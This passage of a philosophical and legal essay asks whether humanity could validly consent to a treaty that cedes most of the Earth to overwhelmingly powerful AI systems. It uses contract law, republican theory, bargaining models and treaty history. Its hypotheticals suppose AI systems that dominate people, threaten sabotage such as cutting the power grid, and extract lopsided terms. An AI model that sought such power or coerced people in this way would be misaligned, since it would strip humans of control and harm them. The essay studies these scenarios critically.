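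The majority required both inequality of bargaining power and an improvident bargain, so inequality alone is not enough. Inequality of bargaining power exists when one party can't adequately protect its own interests in making the contract. A bargain is improvident if it unduly benefits the stronger party or unduly disadvantages the weaker. Uber wanted a stricter test that required overwhelming inequality, a grossly unfair deal, a weaker party without suitable advice, and a stronger party that knew it was taking advantage. The majority rejected that test, partly because exploitation harms the weaker party as much when it is inadvertent as when it is deliberate.

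Humanity would easily meet the first requirement, because one of the court's main examples is a party so dependent on the other that it would accept almost any terms. Good intentions would be no defence for the AI systems. They could pay for humanity to have independent lawyers, but the judges point out that legal advice helps people understand a contract and may do nothing about their desperation or dependence.

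The second requirement is harder to apply. Almost any agreement is better than none for a desperate person, so the court would ask whether the stronger party has gained too much, for instance by charging far above the market price. Planets have no market price, but bargaining theory offers one substitute, which is to ask how equally strong parties would have divided things. Some terms look improvident without any calculation. One example is a deal that gives the AI systems nine-tenths of a planet on which people already live in return for food and medicine for everyone, which would take a minute fraction of the systems' resources. The same supplies would be generous payment if the AI systems asked instead for a promise not to interfere with distant galaxies, to which humanity has little claim.

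The majority also judged the arbitration clause separately from the rest of the contract. It reasoned that the clause made Heller's other rights worthless, because he couldn't afford to enforce them. A treaty could do the same to people on a reserve if it guaranteed their borders forever but sent every complaint to a tribunal appointed by the AI systems.

The other two judges disagreed with this use of unconscionability. Justice Russell Brown thought the clause was invalid because it blocked access to justice, and complained that the majority had greatly expanded the doctrine without saying clearly how to apply it. Justice Suzanne Côté dissented, defending people's freedom to bind themselves, and would have sent the case to arbitration if Uber advanced the money to start it. Brown has a point about ordinary contracts, where one party is nearly always a little stronger than the other, but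 the difference in power between the parties to a reserve would be too large for it to be a borderline case.

The law leaves some doubt about whether an unconscionable bargain lacks valid consent or is merely unfair. The majority says that extreme dependence can impair a person's ability to contract freely, which is a point about consent. But Seana Shiffrin has argued that courts may refuse to enforce such contracts simply because they don't want to help one person exploit another. If she is right, a judge could refuse to enforce the reserve treaty without finding anyone's consent invalid.

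### Consent to a master

Now suppose the offer is very generous. Humanity keeps the whole Earth, and the AI systems ask only for asteroids that nobody uses. People agree gladly, and no court would call the bargain improvident.

According to Philip Pettit's theory of freedom, an arrangement made without threats could still be wrong because one side dominates the other. To be dominated is to be subject to another's power to interfere at will, whether or not the other ever uses it. A slave whose kind master leaves him alone is still unfree, because the master could change his mind. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit holds that this is true however the relation began. If I willingly sign a contract that lets you interfere in my life as you please, you still dominate me. In his view, people's freedom is protected by their ability to contest the decisions of the powerful effectively, and having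 once agreed to that power is no substitute.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this to superintelligence. The paper starts from computer scientist Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark that if we were lucky, computers might keep us as pets. A pet that has the run of the house still depends on its owner's whims. Sparrow argues that an AI system that consults people before it acts protects their freedom only if they can stop it when they remain unconvinced. Citizens can stop a government, in the last resort by overthrowing it. Sparrow holds that even an AI system certain never to want to harm anyone would dominate people, because it could harm them if it did want to. He admits that this example pushes republican intuitions to their limits.

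Unequal power may undo consent only when nothing restrains the stronger side. Most married people sleep beside someone who could kill them, and they don't feel enslaved. The police would arrest a husband who murdered his wife, so he doesn't have complete power over her life, whereas nobody could arrest the AI systems.

Humanity could reasonably object to being dominated by the AI systems, but that domination is a poor reason to call its consent invalid. An enslaved woman could validly agree to marry the man she loved, even though her master could have forbidden the wedding. The AI systems would be just as powerful if humanity rejected the treaty, so they would dominate it either way. An agreement might even reduce the domination slightly, for example by giving people inside the reserve control of machinery that the AI systems need. Sparrow concludes that the danger of domination gives people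 strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence, but this advice applies to an earlier stage, when they can still refuse.

### Colonised peoples who agreed

In *What's Wrong with Colonialism*, Ypi argues that colonialism is wrong, even apart from its massacres, enslavement and plunder, because it creates and upholds a political association that denies its members equal and reciprocal terms. The inequality may lie in how the parties make the rules, in the rules themselves, or in both. Ypi avoids the common objection that the colonisers took land that belonged to others, because theories of land rights have often helped to justify colonies. The eighteenth-century jurist Emer de Vattel, for instance, thought that peoples who lived by hunting and herding held more land than they needed, and couldn't complain if more industrious nations took some of it.

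Ypi requires the consent of people who are offered an association, but treats it only as a rough sign of what they want, since people also consent to manipulative offers. Ypi therefore also requires both sides to negotiate in good faith, which colonisers seldom did. Europeans introduced alcohol, as well as guns that started arms races between neighbouring tribes, and then bargained with peoples who had come to depend on these goods. In the English text of the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi, Maori chiefs ceded sovereignty to Queen Victoria, while the Maori text promised them the unqualified exercise of their chieftainship.

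So colonial rule could wrong a people who had agreed to it. The rule was still unjust if their agreement came from bad-faith dealing or left them without an equal say afterwards. Good government alone wouldn't put this right. Ypi imagines parents who regret forcing their child to marry a drunken bully, and respond by forcing the child to marry someone richer and nicer. The second marriage is an improvement, but the child still has no say in it.

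Ypi also makes a direct claim about power: "An offer with the potential to be coercively imposed is not really an offer" but something more like a threat. Taken literally, this would make every case of silent power a threat, which seems too strong. France could overrun Luxembourg quickly, but that doesn't make every treaty between them a threat. Ypi could reply that allies, courts and voters hold France back, whereas nothing would hold back the AI systems. But the coat was still a gift even though nothing held back the stranger on the empty street. A more plausible version of the claim is that an offer resembles a threat when its recipients have reason to think the other side is ready to impose it.

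On Ypi's account, people might do better with a share in governing everything than with a small territory of their own. Ypi sees no current injustice in the status of Guadeloupe and Martinique, former colonies whose people are now French citizens with full political rights. But Ypi thinks justice has not been done to former colonies that became independent and still depend on France for nearly everything. A reserve with its own flag and parliament that got all its food from the AI systems would be more like these countries than like Guadeloupe and Martinique.

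Such a share would have to be equal, but it is unclear between whom. *The Colonized and the Wrong of Colonialism* (2018) discusses Laura Valentini's objection that Ypi's account is ambiguous about whether colonialism denies equality to colonised individuals or to their group. The distinction would matter a great deal if AI minds outnumbered humans by a million to one. A vote for every mind would leave humans with almost no influence, while one vote for each side would give each human a million times as much influence as each AI mind.

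### Supports for people who are only partly free

Hardly anyone could give valid consent if it required complete freedom. The philosopher Quill Kukla, who writes about consent to sex, starts from this point and agrees, in an interview for the University of Oxford (2026), that autonomy comes in degrees and that partial autonomy is enough for consent. Kukla worries that far fewer people would have come out as queer if others had told them that being unsure meant they couldn't consent.

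Kukla argues that people with limited autonomy need support from their surroundings, which Kukla calls scaffolding. They need to be able to leave, to trust the other person and be safe with them, and to have a community that will help and believe them. For example, a woman's consent may be perfectly adequate even though her partner is richer, older and more confident, if she can stop whenever she likes and walk home to her sister's house. If they live on a remote farm and he keeps the only car keys, her consent is much weaker, even if she says the same words.

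AI systems could create some of the conditions that a vote on the reserve needs. They could leave the other nine-tenths of the Earth untouched for thirty years, so that anyone who disliked the reserve could go home. They could also show that refusing was safe. Suppose humanity turned down their first two proposals over several decades, and each time the food and medicine kept coming and the next proposal was better. People who voted on the third would have good evidence that they could safely refuse again.

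All these supports would still come from the stronger side. The woman can leave her partner partly because he doesn't own her sister's house or command the police. Humans would have no such place to go, and the AI systems could take away the option of going back whenever they liked. Kukla accepts that some relationships are too unequal for any scaffolding to help, as with sex between a parent and child. Humans facing a superintelligence would be as dependent as children, but unlike children they could understand what it means to refuse. Good scaffolding could therefore make their consent adequate when they gave it, but it couldn't give them control over what the AI systems did later.

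### Judging the vote

Whether the original two-thirds vote was valid depends mostly on why people voted yes. If most yes voters privately expected to lose the land anyway and agreed in the hope of better treatment, their consent would be invalid on Dougherty's account. In the story, the AI systems had done nothing to show that refusing would be safe, so this fear would be reasonable and probably widespread. Unequal power doesn't undo consent by itself, but when everyone knows about it and nobody has been assured that they can safely refuse, the resulting fear often will. The AI systems could have removed much of that fear by promising to respect a refusal and then keeping their word when people first refused, which makes their silence harder to excuse.

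If people had safely refused for decades and finally accepted the tenth because they were tired of voting and wanted the best medicine, their consent would be much more likely to be valid. The arguments about exploitation, and the second element in *Heller*, would then count against the terms, because the AI systems got most of a planet while giving up almost nothing. The systems would have permission to use the land, but in fairness they should give more for it or hand some of it back.

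If the AI systems offered the whole Earth after the same long record, the consent could be valid and the terms fair. Pettit and Ypi would still object to the relationship if people had no effective way to challenge what the AI systems did next. Another vote or more land wouldn't help. The AI systems would have to give humans, or someone else who cared about humans, the power to stop them, and it is doubtful that they could do this in a way they couldn't later undo.

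## How would bargaining strength set the size of the share?

Economists use bargaining theory, a branch of game theory, mostly to predict how two self-interested sides would divide something, based on what each could expect if talks failed. In the case of a reserve, the theory helps explain why humanity might get half of everything or hardly anything, and why it would agree to either.

### Splitting the surplus

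Suppose that humanity and the AI systems have a total of S to divide. If they don't agree, humanity gets h and the AI systems get a. This pair of outcomes is the disagreement point. By agreeing, the two sides gain a surplus of S − h − a, which they would otherwise lose to fighting, guarding or wasted effort. In the solution that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950, each side gets its disagreement payoff plus half the surplus, so humanity's share is

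h + (S − h − a)/2

This is the simplest case of the general rule of choosing the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. If humanity's share is x, the product is (x − h)(S − x − a), which is largest when the two gains are equal. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950) describes two ways to derive a solution. One starts from properties that any solution should have, such as wasting nothing and favouring neither side when their positions are identical. The other models the steps of the negotiation.

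Housman (2025), in *The Bargaining Problem*, gave pairs of people four minutes to agree on how to split $10 and a bag of chocolate. If they failed, one person would get $4 and the other nothing. Without the chocolate, an agreement is worth an extra $6 to the pair, so Nash's solution gives $7 to the person who would have got $4 and $3 to the other.

For a reserve, let S be 100 and consider three disagreement points.

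| If there is no agreement | h | a | Surplus | Humanity's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides spend most of what they have guarding against each other | 20 | 20 | 60 | 50 |
| The AI systems take everything, and 2 is lost in the fighting | 0 | 98 | 2 | 1 |
| The AI systems respect humanity's right to 10, and 10 is lost in disputes over the rest | 10 | 80 | 10 | 15 |

The formula simplifies to (S + h − a)/2, so for a given total, only the difference between the two fallbacks matters. A right to 10 raises humanity's share from 1 to 15 because it changes both fallbacks. Humanity gains 5 from the improvement in its own fallback and 9 from the decline in the AI systems' fallback.

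Both sides would agree to all three divisions, because each does better than it would without a deal. The AI systems get 50 instead of 20 in the first case, 99 instead of 98 in the second and 85 instead of 80 in the third. Knowing only that humanity agreed, we couldn't tell whether it had received half of the total or a hundredth.

The formula assumes that payoffs are transferable, meaning that whatever one side gives up is worth as much to the other. This is doubtful here, because the first hundredth of the universe might matter far more to humans than the fiftieth. If the value of a share to humanity rose only with the square root of its size, Nash's general rule would give humanity about 0.67 in the second case instead of 1. People who badly need a little have more to lose if talks fail, so they settle for less. The formula also assumes equal bargaining skill. AI systems that negotiated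 much better than humans might keep nine-tenths of the surplus, leaving humanity with 0.2.

### Threat advantage

The fallbacks may depend on what each side threatens to do. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to cover this. Suppose that both fallbacks are 20, and the AI systems announce that they will sabotage the power grid if talks fail. This would cut humanity's fallback to 5 and the AI systems' to 15. Humanity's share would then fall from 50 to 45, and the AI systems would gain 5 without having to carry out a threat that would hurt them too.

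Several other theorists proposed solutions for bargaining with threats. According to Kalai and Kalai, in *Cooperation in Two Person Games Revisited*, all the major solutions give the same result when two parties have full information and transferable payoffs. The result in the example therefore doesn't depend on using Nash's approach.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the political philosopher John Rawls wrote that giving to each according to his "threat advantage" isn't a conception of justice. He was discussing a lecture by R. B. Braithwaite about two neighbours, Luke and Matthew, who can hear each other through the wall. Luke plays the piano and Matthew the trumpet. Luke prefers silence to both of them playing at once, while Matthew prefers the noise. Matthew can therefore threaten to play every night, and Braithwaite's solution gives him roughly three evenings in five. Rawls objected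 that Matthew's tolerance for noise gives him no better claim to the evenings. A fair division needs a morally acceptable starting point, which bargaining theory doesn't supply.

The same problem arises with the reserve. Two negotiations with the same total and the same disagreement point have the same solution, however the parties reached that point. If the AI systems have a fallback of 98, humanity gets 1, whether they got that fallback by seizing the world's farms or by building factories on asteroids that nobody owned.

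We could set h at what humanity has a right to, using a moral baseline as Nozick and Wertheimer do for threats. But then the moral theory would determine most of humanity's share, and the formula would only divide what is left. The result would also stop being a prediction. If the AI systems would in fact take everything, a share of 15 is at most a claim about what they ought to offer.

### Peace that depends on strength

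In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls contrasts two ways an arrangement can last. In a modus vivendi, each side keeps the peace only because doing so serves its interests, given the other side's strength. His examples include a treaty between two hostile states, and the toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century, when each side would have imposed its faith if it had become strong enough. In the alternative, which Rawls later called stability for the right reasons, people support the terms because they think them fair, and continue to do so even if their side becomes stronger.

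A reserve of 1 that depends on the 2 that fighting would waste is a modus vivendi. If the AI systems developed a weapon that wasted nothing, their fallback would rise to 100, and humanity's share in the next negotiation would be zero. Something like this happened to many Indigenous nations, whose treaty terms got worse as the other side grew stronger. AI systems that thought the original terms were fair would leave the reserve alone even after inventing the weapon.

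A modus vivendi can still last a long time. If fighting would always do the AI systems a little harm, they might leave the reserve alone for a million years without ever asking whether they had a right to the rest. An observer who saw only the undisturbed border couldn't tell whether the AI systems respected it on principle or only to avoid that harm.

### Buchanan's slavery contract

The economist James Buchanan accepted the kind of starting point that Rawls rejected. In *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), he imagines people living without law, who divide their effort between producing goods, stealing them and guarding them. Once nobody can do better by changing his own mix, they have reached what Buchanan calls the natural distribution. Everyone can then gain by agreeing to disarm. If some people are much stronger than others, the weak may agree to work for the strong in return for a little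 more than bare subsistence. Buchanan compares this with a slavery contract, which defines rights as other contracts do and benefits both sides because they spend less on attack and defence.

Suppose slaves produce 100, of which 30 goes on guards and whips, 65 to the masters and 5 to the slaves. If the slaves promise to work willingly, nobody has to pay for the guards. Nash's solution then gives the slaves 20 and the masters 80. Buchanan wanted to explain which rules people could agree on from their actual positions, without an outside standard of justice. Judged that way, the contract is an improvement for everyone.

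The philosopher David Gauthier replied to this in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) with a story about masters who make such an offer. The slaves accept and the masters give up their whips, but the freed slaves then have no reason to go on serving. Twenty was attractive only compared with the 5 they got under the whip, and that threat is gone. Gauthier concluded that people have reason to keep a bargain willingly only if neither side entered it with gains made by worsening the other's position.

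This reply is convincing about masters who give up their power, but AI systems would keep theirs after signing a treaty. They could stop coercing people and start again an hour later, so people on the reserve would go on complying. Gauthier accepts that the stronger party among unequals may do best by coercing the weaker, and that his theory would give it no reason to refrain. His argument does imply that fear would be humans' only reason to keep a coerced agreement, so the treaty would give them no reason to stay on the reserve if they found a safe way to leave.

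### Models of trade with a stronger AI

Thompson (2026) applies similar economics to AI in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, asking how a superintelligence that cares nothing about human welfare would treat people who own something it wants, which in the main example is zinc. Thompson argues that the worst outcome requires three conditions at once: humans can't credibly punish the AI, they can't escape to a rival AI, and the AI cares little about the future.

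Punishment works if it harms humans less than the theft it deters would, for instance when they can easily cut off the AI's electricity. Escape works if people can take their mines and skills to a rival that would take less from them. When both fail, the AI may still hold back, because people who lose everything stop producing. Suppose that seizing all the zinc would bring the AI 100 this year and 10 in every later year, while a tax would bring it 40 every year. The tax is better for the AI if it values next year's income more than two-thirds as much as this year's. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan.

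Thompson also considers an AI that has only one chance to take anything. If people produce just enough to live on, there is little to steal, so the AI may do better by paying them in advance to produce more. Humans have leverage here because they can refuse to work.

In all these cases, human output is worth something to the AI. The AI's patience protects people only while that is true, and a patient AI might well invest in machines to replace them. The list of three conditions seems to leave out this danger. Thompson does discuss a self-sufficient AI that harms people as a side effect of its projects, and suggests that humanity might bribe it to stop, but it is hard to see what anyone could offer an AI that needs nothing from humans.

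The outcome under a single dominant AI also isn't much like a reserve. The AI taxes people because it wants them to keep working, and it never trades with them because taxing them takes fewer resources. Thompson grants that it might enslave them instead, and would then provide food, health care and education as far as these raised output. This is close to Buchanan's slavery contract, except that the people enslaved don't agree to it.

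Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* begins with a more even contest. Each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing, and if both attack, each gets 1,000. Whatever the other does, each side does better by attacking, so both attack and get 1,000 each. Salib and Goldstein propose to change this by giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue. Humans and AI systems could then make many small trades, with each side gaining 3 per trade. After 1,667 trades, each side would have earned more than the 5,000 that a successful attack would bring.

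Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed. But even an endless series of trades worth 3 each adds up to more than 5,000 only if each side values the next trade at more than 99.94% of the current one. The payoffs are illustrative, but the choice between trade and war could clearly be closer than the example suggests.

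In this model, humans have leverage because they might win a war, could destroy valuable resources while losing one, and can do work worth paying for. The model also depends on courts that can make both sides keep their contracts. Salib and Goldstein therefore limit their argument to AI systems of moderate power. If the systems could reliably overpower humanity and had nothing to gain from trade, they write, granting them rights would make no difference: "We are dead either way." They also explain that a contract not to fight wouldn't work, because if one side broke it and won, there would be no court left to hear the case. A treaty creating a reserve would have the same problem.

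In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) proposes a social contract under which AI systems would have a right not to be deleted and would own the computers they run on. The systems would have reason to keep the contract because they rely on people to maintain power grids and supply chains, and because many separate AI systems would join with humans to stop any one of them from taking over. Sekatskaya accepts that an advanced system might eventually automate all physical work, so humans could lose the leverage they get from maintaining infrastructure. They could also lose the support of other AI systems if those systems found it easier to agree among themselves at humanity's expense.

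### If humans have nothing to sell

Salib and Goldstein use the theory of comparative advantage to argue that even much more capable AI systems could have a reason to trade with people, as these models assume. A tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 in lost work. She would do better to pay a slower accountant $300. Similarly, an AI that is short of computer chips might pay people to look after its servers so that it can use every chip for something more valuable.

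The size of the share depends on which resource the AI is short of. Humans can live without advanced chips but not without energy. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that if energy were the scarce resource, the AI would do better to take the world's power supply and let people starve.

Comparative advantage can also make trading with people better than ignoring them, but replacing them may be better still. Farmers who bought tractors could still have found small jobs for their horses, but few of those jobs would have paid for the hay. An AI that kept humans only for their work would have a similar reason to replace them with machines that took up less land.

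If the AI systems gained nothing from human work and lost nothing by fighting, the surplus in Nash's formula would be zero. Humanity would get h, the amount they would have left it anyway. A reserve could still exist if the AI systems had slight regard for people, but its size would depend on that regard, not on bargaining.

### Signing early

If bargaining strength sets the share, humanity should want to negotiate while it still has some. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which a war would destroy 20 out of a total of 100 and each side has an even chance of winning what is left. Each side can expect 40 from fighting, so Nash's solution gives each 50. If the AI systems later have a 99% chance of winning a war that would destroy only 2, humanity can expect 0.98 from fighting, and its share falls to 1.98.

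But an early agreement helps humanity only if the AI systems still keep it after the balance of power changes. Suppose that humanity agrees to a half share when both fallbacks are 20, and gives up its means of resisting. A decade later the fallbacks are 0 and 98, as in the second row of the table. The AI systems could now demand a new negotiation, which would leave humanity with 1. If people expect this, the early agreement is worth less to them than the 20 they would get by refusing it. On these numbers, they should sign only if they think the AI systems are at least 39% likely to keep their word. The political scientist James Fearon called this a commitment problem, and argued in 1995 that it helps to explain why rational states sometimes go to war even though both would prefer a settlement.

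Humans could try to keep some leverage. Salib and Goldstein suggest a mechanism that would cripple advanced chip production if AI systems attacked, hurting them much more than people. If it cut the AI systems' later fallback from 98 to 60, humanity's share would rise from 1 to 20. Humans would then have a threat advantage of their own, at least until the AI systems found a way to disable the mechanism. Any leverage that lasted would make the reserve more stable, because the AI systems would lose something by taking it.

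If the AI systems kept to the half share once they could safely take 98, their bargaining position wouldn't explain it. They might do so because they thought they owed it to humanity, and whether they did owe it would depend on more than the size of the share. Suppose humans bargain badly in the early case and accept 25, when they could safely have refused and kept 20. Their consent may well be valid, and the AI systems would then have a duty to leave them the 25. Now suppose the AI systems threaten to kill everyone but, out of kindness, demand only half. Humanity's consent is invalid, even though it ends up with twice as much.

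## Did international law come to treat unequal treaties as void?

Strong states have often made weaker ones sign treaties, and international lawyers have changed their minds over four centuries about whether such treaties bind. An unequal treaty is one that people attack as invalid or unjust, either because a stronger state imposed it or because its terms are one-sided. Either complaint can apply without the other, since a weak state may be forced to accept fair terms or may freely accept terrible ones. Modern treaty law accepts a narrow version of the complaint about force but has no general rule against one-sided terms.

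### When force made no difference

Hugo Grotius, in *The Rights of War and Peace* (1625), and Emer de Vattel, in *The Law of Nations* (1758), both regarded unequal alliances as a normal part of diplomacy. A small state might promise a large one deference, money or troops in return for protection. Grotius compared the weaker ally to a client in Roman law, who owed his patron respect but was still a free man. Vattel likewise thought that the weaker ally remained sovereign as long as it governed itself. On this view, humanity could accept a very unequal alliance with the AI systems and still rule its reserve. But Grotius also warned that when an alliance has no end date, a much stronger ally tends gradually to become the ruler, especially once it has garrisons in the weaker ally's towns.

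An unjust war didn't invalidate the treaty that ended it, either. Rasmussen (2025), in *Lawful Ends to Unlawful Wars*, explains that Grotius doubted whether a state could in good conscience keep what it had extorted in an unjust war. But Grotius thought the treaty was still legally valid, because he presumed that a war was lawful if a legitimate sovereign had declared it. Vattel made one exception, for crushing terms imposed by a greedy conqueror. He called the result oppression rather than peace, and wrote that the victims could throw it off as soon as they were able.

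Lawyers defended the general rule by pointing to its effects. The eighteenth-century jurist Jean-Jacques Burlamaqui argued that a state that couldn't rely on its enemy to keep a peace treaty would have to destroy the enemy instead. Craven (2005), in *What Happened to Unequal Treaties?*, finds similar reasoning in a textbook by the American lawyer Henry Wheaton, which advisers to the Chinese and Japanese governments used in translation. Wheaton said that the welfare of society requires private contracts made under duress to be void, but that it also requires a defeated nation to keep its treaties, since otherwise wars would end only in "the utter subjugation and ruin of the weaker party".

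Wheaton's argument resembles the defence of Hobbes's view of captives' promises, and it was stronger for the European states of his time than it would be for a reserve. A defeated France could recover within a generation and attack again, so its enemies had good reason to want a promise they could rely on. AI systems with overwhelming power would have no such reason. Even between European states, Wheaton's argument bases the treaty's force on the usefulness of binding treaties, whether or not the loser meaningfully consented.

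### The treaties with China, Japan and Siam

Britain defeated China in the First Opium War and made it sign the Treaty of Nanking in 1842. Over the next three decades, more than a dozen Western governments obtained similar treaties from China, Japan and Siam (now Thailand). The treaties opened certain ports to foreign trade, exempted foreigners from the local courts and put them under the jurisdiction of their own consuls. They also fixed import duties, at 5% in China and 3% in Siam. Most had no time limit, and most gave each Western state any privilege that another later obtained. In a few, China or Siam also gave up territory, including Hong Kong.

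Craven separates three objections that people in these countries raised. The first was about status, because a state that can't try foreigners for crimes on its own soil hardly seems sovereign. The second was that the Western powers had used force to get the treaties. The third was that the treaties gave nearly all the rights to the Western powers. For instance, no Western government let a Chinese consul try Chinese people in its cities.

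The Western powers used widely varying degrees of force. China signed several of the treaties after losing wars. Japan and Siam mostly signed because they had heard what happened to China and could see the warships. Townsend Harris, the American consul in Japan, negotiated his treaty of 1858 on the understanding that Britain would use force if Japan conceded nothing. In 1854, Japanese officials had offered the British admiral James Stirling a treaty because they wrongly believed his squadron had come to Nagasaki for one. He had apparently come only to ask Japan to stay neutral in Britain's war with Russia.

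Stirling's treaty closely parallels the silent-power case. Nobody had threatened Japan over a treaty, but its officials knew what a British squadron could do and gave way. If they did so out of fear of an attack, Japan's consent was invalid on Dougherty's account, even though the British weren't planning one. Most nineteenth-century lawyers would have thought the treaty binding even if Stirling had shelled the town.

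Chinese governments attacked the treaties for decades. In 1926 China denounced its 1865 treaty with Belgium. Belgium took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the main international court of the time, but China refused to take part and the two countries eventually settled. In 1928 the new Nationalist government declared that all expired unequal treaties were at an end, and that it would end the others by proper procedure. Soviet jurists made a bolder claim. Kozhevnikov wrote that the rule that states must keep their treaties had never covered "annexationist and enslaving agreements". On that view, oppressive terms make a treaty void however it came about.

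Rasmussen notes that the Soviet Union was occupying and annexing the Baltic states and parts of Poland while it argued for a broad ban on coerced treaties. This hypocrisy helps explain why Western lawyers treated the doctrine as propaganda, though it doesn't refute the argument. Britain and the United States gave up their consular courts in China by agreement in 1943, largely because of the war with Japan, and no court had ruled that inequality made the treaties void.

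### From the ban on war to the Vienna Convention

Locke held that wrongful force can't create an obligation. For most of modern history this principle had little use between states, because lawyers didn't regard war as wrongful. In 1927 the international lawyer Hersch Lauterpacht predicted that the law would have to stop accepting treaties made under duress once the community of nations was properly organised. A year later, governments signed the Paris Peace Pact, giving up war as a way of settling disputes, and sixty-two countries eventually joined. If a state may not attack its neighbour, it is hard to see how it could gain new rights by threatening an attack.

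In 1931 Japan occupied Manchuria, in northern China, and set up a puppet state there. The United States announced that it would not recognise changes brought about by breaking the Pact, a policy now called the Stimson Doctrine after its secretary of state, Henry Stimson. In 1932 the Assembly of the League of Nations declared that its members should not recognise any treaty made by such means.

The Munich Agreement of 1938 also weakened Burlamaqui's argument, because conceding did not save the weaker party from ruin. Czechoslovakia gave up the Sudetenland to Germany under threat of invasion and with British and French approval, and Germany occupied Prague six months later.

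Article 2(4) of the 1945 United Nations Charter generally bans states from threatening or using force against each other. The Charter allows force in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. UN legal experts then spent years drafting a rule on coerced treaties. Some wanted to let the coerced state decide whether to cancel such a treaty, but the group eventually recommended making it void from the start. Delegates from 103 countries debated the draft in Vienna in 1968 and 1969, and the rule became Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties.

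### What Article 52 requires

Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if it was obtained by the threat or use of force in violation of the principles of the UN Charter.

"Force" here means armed force. A threat counts if it would be unlawful to carry it out. Merely having an army doesn't count, and in 1996 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that even an announced readiness to use nuclear weapons need not be an unlawful threat. The judges were discussing deterrence, in which a state says it will strike only if attacked. A state that threatened to strike anyone who refused its treaty would be making an unlawful threat.

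The force must also be unlawful. Suppose a country invades its neighbour, loses, and signs a peace treaty because the neighbour's army is marching on its capital. The invader can't later escape the treaty by claiming duress. But a victim that goes beyond what self-defence requires may lose its protection against such a claim. Rasmussen thinks the victim also probably couldn't annex the invader's land, because lawyers increasingly treat the ban on annexation as a separate rule. This is close to Locke's view that even a just conqueror may take only limited compensation.

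Rasmussen argues that the Security Council can also make a coerced treaty valid by approving it afterwards, as it seems to have done with the second Minsk agreement of 2015, in which Ukraine made concessions after Russia had seized Crimea and backed separatists in the east. Other scholars reject this argument. If Rasmussen is right, a coerced treaty's validity depends partly on the Council's five permanent members, each of which can veto a resolution, including one against itself.

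It is harder to say when force has "procured" a treaty. Rasmussen describes a state that invades a border region and gets stuck in a stalemate. Both armies go home, and much later the two countries settle the border before a neutral judge, with some concessions to the invader. They would never have negotiated without the invasion, but they have long since stopped threatening each other, and both now gain from the deal. Rasmussen thinks this treaty is valid because force must be a fairly direct cause of a treaty to void it. Najandimanesh, in *Bombs for Bargains*, proposes that force must have had a "decisive influence" on the decision to sign, even if other pressures also mattered. Both tests would void a treaty that a state signed to stop bombs from falling the next morning, but they might give different results for one it signed ten years later with the same bombers still in place.

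A treaty that fails the test is void from the beginning and in full, whereas in most countries a victim of duress can choose whether to cancel a contract or keep it. This difference can hurt the victim. Urbanová (2025), in *Validity of a Potential Peace Treaty Between Ukraine and the Russian Federation*, points out that the parts of a coerced treaty that helped Ukraine would be void too. The parties keep the duties they already had, so an aggressor must still stop fighting, but it is not bound by anything extra it promised in the treaty.

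The drafters accepted this harshness because they wanted to protect other countries as well as the victim. If no coerced treaty can give good title to land, states have less to gain from coercing anyone. A victim can still carry out the terms if it prefers. In 1981 the US Justice Department advised that the agreements that freed American hostages from Iran were probably void for coercion, but President Reagan honoured them anyway.

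Article 51 covers threats against the people who negotiate. An ambassador's signature has no legal effect if someone got it by threatening to hurt his children or expose an affair, even if nobody has threatened his country. In 1939 German leaders bullied the Czechoslovak president, Emil Hácha, through the night until he signed his country over. They also threatened to bomb Prague, so his case would fall under both articles.

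Enforcement is the weakest part of the system. When states disagree about whether a treaty is void under Article 52, the Convention sends them to conciliators, whose report isn't binding, so the coercing state can ignore it. Rasmussen concludes that other governments may refuse to recognise a treaty they believe is void, but that in practice they have a firm duty to refuse only after an authoritative body has ruled.

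### Pressure without soldiers

At Vienna, delegates from the Soviet bloc and many poorer countries wanted "force" to include economic and political pressure. Most of the industrialised democracies refused. As a compromise, the conference kept the narrow rule and adopted a separate, non-binding declaration that condemned military, political and economic coercion in the making of treaties. A treaty that a state obtains by cutting off another's food imports may therefore be valid, even though the same treaty would be void if the state had obtained it by bombing a port.

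Critics say that this line protects strong states, which can usually get their way without using armed force. Craven doubts that the rule would have covered many of the treaties that first provoked the complaint. Britain would probably not have defended the Opium War as self-defence, so the Treaty of Nanking might be void under the rule. But the treaties with Siam and some of those with Japan resulted from threats that were only implied. A stronger state can also nearly always find some legal excuse for using force, which the weaker state then has to disprove.

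Ian Sinclair, a British lawyer who wrote a leading book on the Convention, defended the narrow rule. He warned that if economic pressure could void treaties, almost any treaty between a rich country and a poor one would be open to challenge. Others add that nobody can measure how equal a treaty is, because a state may make a concession in one agreement in return for a benefit in another. Some good treaties, such as those in which states promise to prevent genocide, involve no exchange.

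Formal equality can also help the weak. Once a treaty is in force, both sides have the same right to interpret it and complain about breaches, however unequal they were when they signed. A poor country that could cancel its treaties by pleading weakness might struggle to find anyone to sign one with it, which is the same problem as the farmer's loan.

These defences are strong against a rule that voids every treaty between unequal parties, but weaker against one like the rule in *Heller*, which requires both inequality and a seriously one-sided bargain. Such a rule would void a treaty that fixed a country's tariffs forever in return for almost nothing, without endangering ordinary trade agreements. But Uber couldn't refuse to appear in court in *Heller*, whereas states usually have to agree before the ICJ can hear a case against them. Each government would therefore mostly apply a vague rule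 about fairness to its own advantage.

Craven also notes that people who dismiss the problem of unequal treaties often make two arguments that contradict each other: that inequality is everywhere and no law could remove it, and that the ban on force has already solved the problem. Sinclair avoids the contradiction by denying that Article 52 is about consent. In his view, a state's consent is just its formal signature and ratification, which coercion doesn't invalidate, and the treaty is void as a penalty for the illegal use of force.

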